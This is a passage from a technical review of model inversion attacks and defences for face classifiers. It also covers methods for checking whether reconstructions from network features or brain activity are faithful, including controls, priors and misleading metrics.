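where δ is a tiny perturbation that makes the current network mistake person y for person y′. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to keep answering y, but AT-AT rewards the answer y′. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to AT-AT, attack success fell from 84% to 6.5%. The added loss clearly caused the fall. It also changed the gradients that the attack follows, so the experiment cannot tell whether facial information disappeared or became harder to reach.

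One AT-AT network had an ordinary accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 95.8% without a defence. Under perturbations of 0.00001, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 96.0%. That perturbation is about one four-hundredth of a brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. At eight brightness levels, the undefended network also failed completely. Someone who was not already using a robust network may therefore lose little in practice.

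### A better attack on the same models

Torp and colleagues had excluded defences that mainly disrupt the attacker's gradients. When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to such defences and to common training methods, its pseudo-R² fell to 0.317. They suspected the standard attack was failing on models that still leaked training data.

They kept PPA's generator but multiplied the learning rate by ten and replaced the loss with either cross-entropy or a variant of it. The variant sets the target probability to about 1.05 for the chosen person and slightly below zero for everyone else. Its derivative with respect to the chosen person's logit is about p_c − 1.05, where p_c is the classifier's confidence in that person, so the gradient still guides the search when p_c reaches 1.

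The table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. NegLS trains a network to be overconfident, Trap-MID adds a decoy to mislead the attack, and MIDRE erases random parts of the training images. Mixup, a common training method, blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Training method | Test accuracy | PPA | Best of PPA and two adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
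| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS looked almost as safe as AT-AT under the standard attack, but most of that apparent safety disappeared when the attack combined a higher learning rate with cross-entropy. The developers of NegLS had tried these changes only separately. On CelebA, a second face dataset, the combination raised the attack's success against NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%, and it helped the IF-GMI attack less than the standard one.

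Smith and colleagues then refitted the robustness formula on the original types of model and tested it on the others. The pseudo-R² was 0.598 with the standard attack, 0.655 with the adapted attacks, and 0.740 when they also scored the faces with an adversarially trained classifier. These results support a general trade-off between privacy and robustness, but the typical error was still 16 percentage points, too large to certify a particular defence. The coefficient for the smallest perturbation also had the opposite sign from the one Torp and colleagues reported, so the formula's separate terms are not reliable estimates of how much each affects privacy.

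### False certainty

*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific explanation for BiDO, MIDRE and NegLS. An attack begins with generated faces of people outside the training set. If the classifier already assigns many of these faces to the target with high confidence, the search can meet its objective without finding a face that resembles the real person.

On strangers' faces, average confidence was 0.42 for an undefended network, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for NegLS. Zhang and colleagues trained eight versions of each defence. For each defence, attacks tended to succeed less often against the versions that were more confident on strangers' faces, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

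They also changed the networks' confidence directly by dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. For the defended networks, raising T from 4 to 35 lowered confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack success from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended network more confident reduced attack success from 90% to 56%.

An attacker with the weights can easily make the same division, so this part of the defence only obstructs the search. How it does so is less certain. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the gradient shrinks once confidence is high, but they also say that PPA's gradient steps use normalised logits. If normalisation cancels the temperature, the intervention must have worked mainly through PPA's first and last stages, which rank candidate faces by confidence.

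Classifiers can resist attack for reasons other than false certainty. TL-DMI resists PPA even though its confidence on strangers is only slightly raised. BiDO+, a version of BiDO trained on additional outside images, lowered confidence on strangers to 0.22, but attack success rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%.

False certainty can make a face recognition system unsafe. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of known people, a network defended with NegLS also accepted 97.6% of strangers, compared with 19.4% for the undefended network. The damage depends on the threshold, because both networks were about equally likely to give a known face higher confidence than a stranger's.

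Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead. On FaceScrub, it reduced PPA's success rate from 85.9% to 10.9%, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and reduced confidence on strangers to 0.27. Under perturbations of 0.0005, the Mixup model lost only about nine points of accuracy, whereas AT-AT's accuracy fell to zero. If this protection is real, its trade-off with robustness is much milder than Smith and colleagues suggest.

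However, Zhang and colleagues used only the attacks' default settings. Smith and colleagues' adapted attack reached 90.6% against a weaker form of Mixup, in which most blends stay close to one of the two images. The stronger form blends the images more evenly and may resist the adapted attack better, but until someone tests this, the 10.9% is not a safe estimate of leakage.

### What the defences remove and what they cost

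A low success rate shows only that a particular attack failed. On FaceScrub, the adapted attacks show that much of the apparent protection from NegLS, Trap-MID and weak Mixup came from hindering the attack without removing the information it sought. MID and TL-DMI still leaked much less than an undefended network under the same attacks. They may remove some visible information, or that information may still be there for a better attack to recover.

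AT-AT has the strongest case for removing visible information, but it may still be vulnerable to untested attacks that don't use gradients. Its alignment score was only 0.021, compared with 0.144 for an undefended network, so it gives a gradient search almost no guidance. But Trap-MID scored even lower, at 0.011, and an adapted attack still succeeded against it. A useful further test would be an attack that ranks many generated faces without using gradients.

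No defence can remove all the information an attacker could use while the classifier still works. To recognise a person in new photographs, the classifier must respond differently to that person's face than to others, and an attacker can use this difference to choose among generated faces. *The Secret Revealer* proves a formal link between a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion.

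The loss of accuracy varies widely with the dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-152, the defences other than Mixup and AT-AT lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.8 points on FaceScrub and by 4.5 to 16.4 points on CelebA. AT-AT also did worse in these tests than in its developers' own, losing 4.3 points on FaceScrub and still leaking 20.7%, so its benefit appears to depend on careful tuning.

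## Judging what a reconstruction shows

Suppose that a network's features carry no information about colour. Suppose also that the prior comes from photographs in which 90% of objects of some kind are yellow and the rest are blue. Bayes' rule gives

p(yellow | Φ₀) = p(Φ₀ | yellow) · p(yellow) / p(Φ₀).

The features are equally probable for either colour, so p(Φ₀ | yellow) equals p(Φ₀) and the posterior probability of yellow is 0.9. An inverter that samples correctly from the posterior makes the object yellow in 90% of its pictures, even when the photographed object was blue. Every picture may look convincing, but the object's colour in it is not evidence about the network or the photograph.

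Average accuracy can hide an inverter's failure to recover colour from the features. If 90% of the test photographs show yellow objects and the rest show blue ones, an inverter that always answers "yellow" is right 90% of the time but wrong about every blue object. If the features do carry some colour information, and those from a particular photograph are four times as probable for a blue object as for a yellow one, the odds of yellow fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. The colour of the inverter's samples then depends on the photograph, and one can test for that dependence.

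### Feed the reconstruction back

The check that needs the least computation is to measure how far the reconstruction's features are from the target features. Interpreting that distance requires a scale, so Feather and colleagues compared their metamers with random pairs of natural inputs. In the November 2026 comparison by Perera and colleagues, the same method had an average feature distance of 0.052 on ConvNeXt and 0.591 on Swin, yet the Swin reconstructions were slightly closer to the originals by LPIPS. It helps to compare the distance with two others from the same layer, one between unrelated photographs and one between a photograph and a barely altered copy, such as a recompressed one.

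A reconstruction has failed if its representation is as far from the target representation as that of an unrelated photograph. A close match shows only that the image is in or near the preimage, the set of inputs that the network maps to the target. That set may also contain images that look like static.

Feeding an edited copy back into the network reveals more about a particular detail. For example, one can recolour the yellow object blue and leave everything else unchanged. If the features stay the same, they do not determine the object's colour, and the yellow came from the prior. If they change more than they do for a recompressed copy, they carry some colour information. The edit has to look natural, because the network may otherwise respond to traces of the editing.

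### Draw several samples

When samples match the target equally well but differ in some detail, the features don't determine that detail. Agreement between samples is harder to interpret, because it can come from a strong prior as well as from the features. A few samples can also agree by chance. In the colour example, five samples are all yellow 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one blue sample requires 29 samples. A generator that produces too little variety also makes the features look more informative than they are.

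### Replace the features

The next check is to run the same inverter on another image's features, with the same settings and random seeds, and score the result against the first image. Whatever score remains comes from the prior and the metric. *Seeing Without Seeing* proposes this control for brain decoding and reports the drop,

Λ = score with the right features − score with another image's features.

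It recommends measuring the drop twice, once with features from any other image and once with features from an image in the same category. If an inverter recovers only the category "dog", replacing the dog's features with a car's lowers the score, but replacing them with another dog's hardly changes it. Nobody has yet validated Λ as a general measure, but the logic applies equally to features taken directly from a network.

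In the EEG study by Li and colleagues, shuffling the predictions lowered pixel correlation from 0.28 to 0.11 but reduced SSIM much less, to 0.40. Four earlier methods had SSIM scores of only 0.34 to 0.37 with the right recordings. Those methods used different generators and settings, so the comparison isn't a ranking, but it shows that an SSIM score means little by itself. An even simpler control is a class-average picture, which scored slightly higher than an attack's reconstructions in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*.

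A clear drop shows that the right features influenced the output, but not which details they determined. Removing the features is a less reliable control, because an inverter that was always given features during training may behave oddly without them.

### Change the prior, then the test images

One can also swap in a generator trained on images in which only 10% of the objects are yellow. If the same features now give mostly blue objects, the colour came from the prior. Details that survive the swap are more likely to come from the features, though two generators trained on similar photographs may share biases. A much weaker prior avoids this problem but may not show details that the features contain.

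Test images that contradict the prior provide stronger evidence. A blue object comes out blue by luck one time in ten, so five out of five would come out blue by luck once in 100,000 trials. The experimenter has to choose these images before seeing any results. Failure is harder to interpret, because the generator may be unable to produce unusual images whatever the features contain.

### Compare with the original

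The last check requires the original, so it can be done only in tests. It should cover particular details as well as overall scores. Good calibration is not enough, because samples can be well calibrated even when the features contribute nothing. In the colour example, the samples suggest yellow 90% of the time, and 90% of the objects are yellow. Calibration therefore tests whether the prior suits the test photographs. Test results apply to a new reconstruction only if it comes from the same network and layer and a similar kind of photograph.

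### Spurious reconstructions from brain activity

Brain decoding provides some of the clearest examples of convincing pictures with little evidence behind them. Many decoders predict a vision network's features from brain activity, then use an image generator to turn those features into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such systems that use fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, and text-to-image diffusion models. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which both systems' developers had used, the pictures captured the subjects of the photographs and, for one system, most of the layout.

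The team then tried a dataset whose test categories do not appear in its training set. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. The systems produced realistic scenes even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. iCNN, an older method that searches for an image matching predicted features of the classifier VGG19, gave faithful results on both datasets. The same laboratory developed iCNN and collected the second dataset, so this comparison may favour iCNN.

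A second test does not have that weakness. The team shuffled the recorded values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) across the test images, so the values no longer corresponded to what the person had seen. When they then followed one system's published procedure of generating five pictures and keeping the one most similar to the original, they still obtained convincing matches.

Selection explains part of this result. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, calculate the chance that at least one of m independent attempts looks convincing as

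1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ,

where γ is the chance for a single attempt with no real information. If γ is one in 50, the best of 20 attempts looks convincing a third of the time.

The dataset made lucky matches more likely. Its image descriptions fell into about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test sets shared them. Both systems use linear regression to predict features, and its predictions are always weighted sums of the training features:

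ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N.

Suppose every training image has the features (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). The third number of any prediction is then 0, whatever the brain activity. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. When they removed a whole cluster from the training set, often none of the features predicted for that cluster's test images pointed to the correct cluster. In simulations, adding more training clusters solved the problem, and the number needed grew only linearly with the number of feature dimensions.

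Finally, they gave the generators each photograph's true features instead of predicted ones. The text-guided systems produced a different picture of the same subject, so even perfect predictions from brain activity would not have recovered the photograph. Li and colleagues measured a similar limit. With a photograph's true semantic features, their generator's pictures matched the right photograph in 99.98% of CLIP comparisons but had a pixel correlation of only 0.29. With the true autoencoder code, the correlation was 0.997.

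Shirakawa and colleagues tested two systems on one person's data from each dataset and judged several results by eye, so their findings do not show that all brain reconstructions are spurious. Li and colleagues' matches did depend on the right recordings, but controls that check for this are uncommon. *Seeing Without Seeing* examined ten studies of imagined pictures and found that one fully reported a suitable control with mismatched data, five partly reported one, and none reported testing its generator with true features.

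### How metrics mislead

Blurry reconstructions can score well on PSNR. In Perera and colleagues' comparison, two inverters had almost the same PSNR on ConvNeXt, 20.85 and 20.78 dB, but FIDs of 106 and 4. Realism scores don't compare a reconstruction with its original, so FeatInv could have the best MUSIQ score despite an LPIPS about twice that of the new method.

Kamitani and Shirakawa measure the evidence from a realistic appearance with a likelihood ratio:

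Pr(looks real | faithful) / Pr(looks real | not faithful).

A modern generator is likely to produce a realistic picture whether or not the reconstruction is faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that a faithful reconstruction looks realistic with probability 0.95 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.90. The ratio is 1.06, so a realistic picture barely changes the odds that the reconstruction is faithful. Identifying the true image among 100 candidates is a stronger test. If a faithful reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and an unfaithful one 1%, success multiplies those odds by 90. Sharpening the picture afterwards cannot add information about the original, because it uses only the same features.

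Identification tests have a weakness of their own, because the result depends on the wrong answers on offer. In a common version, the reconstruction has to be closer to its original than to one other test image. Suppose that the test set has k equally large categories and that the system recovers the category but nothing else. The other image belongs to the same category with probability 1/k, and the system then has to guess. Shirakawa and colleagues give the expected accuracy as

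(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q,

where q is its accuracy when the categories differ. With q = 1, the score is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, even though the system cannot tell one dog from another.

A reconstruction's score also depends on who or what judges it. *Seeing Without Seeing* cites one set of iCNN reconstructions that scored 66% when people made the two-way choice and 42% when CLIP did, where chance was 50%. A network that helped make a reconstruction is an especially poor judge of it. Kamitani and Shirakawa report that pictures made from decoded CLIP features scored about 75% when CLIP identified them, but near chance on pixel correlation. This result comes from their group's reanalysis of another team's study.

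### False positives in attack scores

The second classifier that usually scores model inversion attacks is not fully independent of the network under attack. For its face experiments, for example, *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* fine-tuned this classifier on the same private photographs used to train the attacked network. An image that fools one network may also fool another trained on the same data.

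In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) looked for false positives, which are reconstructions that the second classifier accepts although they do not look like the target. They used Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images, as an alternative evaluator. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. In a test on real photographs, its answer was "yes" for 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching pairs.

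They scored 27 attack set-ups in both ways, and the table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of Gemini's rejections that the second classifier accepted.

| Attack and private data | Generator's training data | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini | Rejections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA on FaceScrub | Photographs of faces | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI on FaceScrub | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
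| PLG-MI on CelebA | Other CelebA faces | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| PPA on Stanford Dogs | Photographs of animals | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% |

In the first row, the classifier accepted 94.6% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted and 90.1% of those it rejected. The likelihood ratio is 1.05, so the classifier's approval gives almost no information about whether Gemini would judge that there is a resemblance. The classifier's and Gemini's success rates are much closer for dogs, where a reconstruction only has to show a typical member of the breed.

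Ho and colleagues attribute the false positives to adversarial features that transfer between the two classifiers. As a control, they assigned random names to photographs of strangers. The second classifier accepted only 0.9% of these, compared with 89.0% of the failed reconstructions from PPA. The failures are therefore not like random faces, but some may resemble the target slightly, though not enough for Gemini to count them as a match. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control.

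Gemini also makes mistakes. Of the reconstructions that people judged to be failures, the second classifier accepted 43.7% and Gemini accepted 15.1%. In a separate check on 215 reconstructions, Gemini accepted 22.9% of those that people had rejected. The human judgements cover far fewer images than Gemini's, but they also show that false positives are common.

The choice of judge can also change how defences rank. On a ResNet-101, TL-DMI lowered PPA's success rate from 84.7% to 34.2% as measured by the second classifier, but only from 28.7% to 25.1% as measured by Gemini, so most of its apparent benefit in this test was a reduction in false positives. RoLSS, a defence that removes some of the network's shortcut connections, did worse than TL-DMI by the classifier's measure (43.5%) but better by Gemini's (19.5%). NegLS did best by both measures, at 16.6% and 10.5%, though these tests did not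 include the stronger attacks that Smith and colleagues later used against it.

### What success and failure establish

If reconstructions are faithful and clearly better than the controls, the features contained the information needed to recover the images, given the prior. That may be very little information. If the prior allows only 1,000 photographs, about ten bits are enough to identify one, and the inverter can reproduce all 150,528 numbers in that photograph perfectly. A claim about what a layer retains should therefore name the prior, as in "recoverable from this layer with a generator trained on faces".

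A failed reconstruction does not show that the information was absent. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, the generator may have been unable to produce the image, or the inverter may have been too weak. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the true features of the 19-layer network VGG19 with three priors. A plain pixel search gave reasonable pictures up to about the 11th layer, an untrained generator up to the 13th, and a generator trained on natural images up to the 15th. They showed only three example images, but every method used the same features at each layer, so the plain search's failure at the 13th layer was not due to missing information.

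The same mistake can make a defence look effective. On the DISCO-protected features that Perera and colleagues tested, one of the simpler inverters had a segmentation score of 4.8%, compared with 60.2% for the new method. Someone who tested only the simpler inverter would have concluded that DISCO had removed the objects' outlines.

Showing that information is absent requires a different kind of evidence, such as two plausible images that differ in the detail in question but have the same features. The recolouring test is a search for such a pair. One pair is enough to show that the features do not determine the colour in that photograph. Supporting a general claim requires such pairs for many photographs, with features that match to the precision available to an observer.
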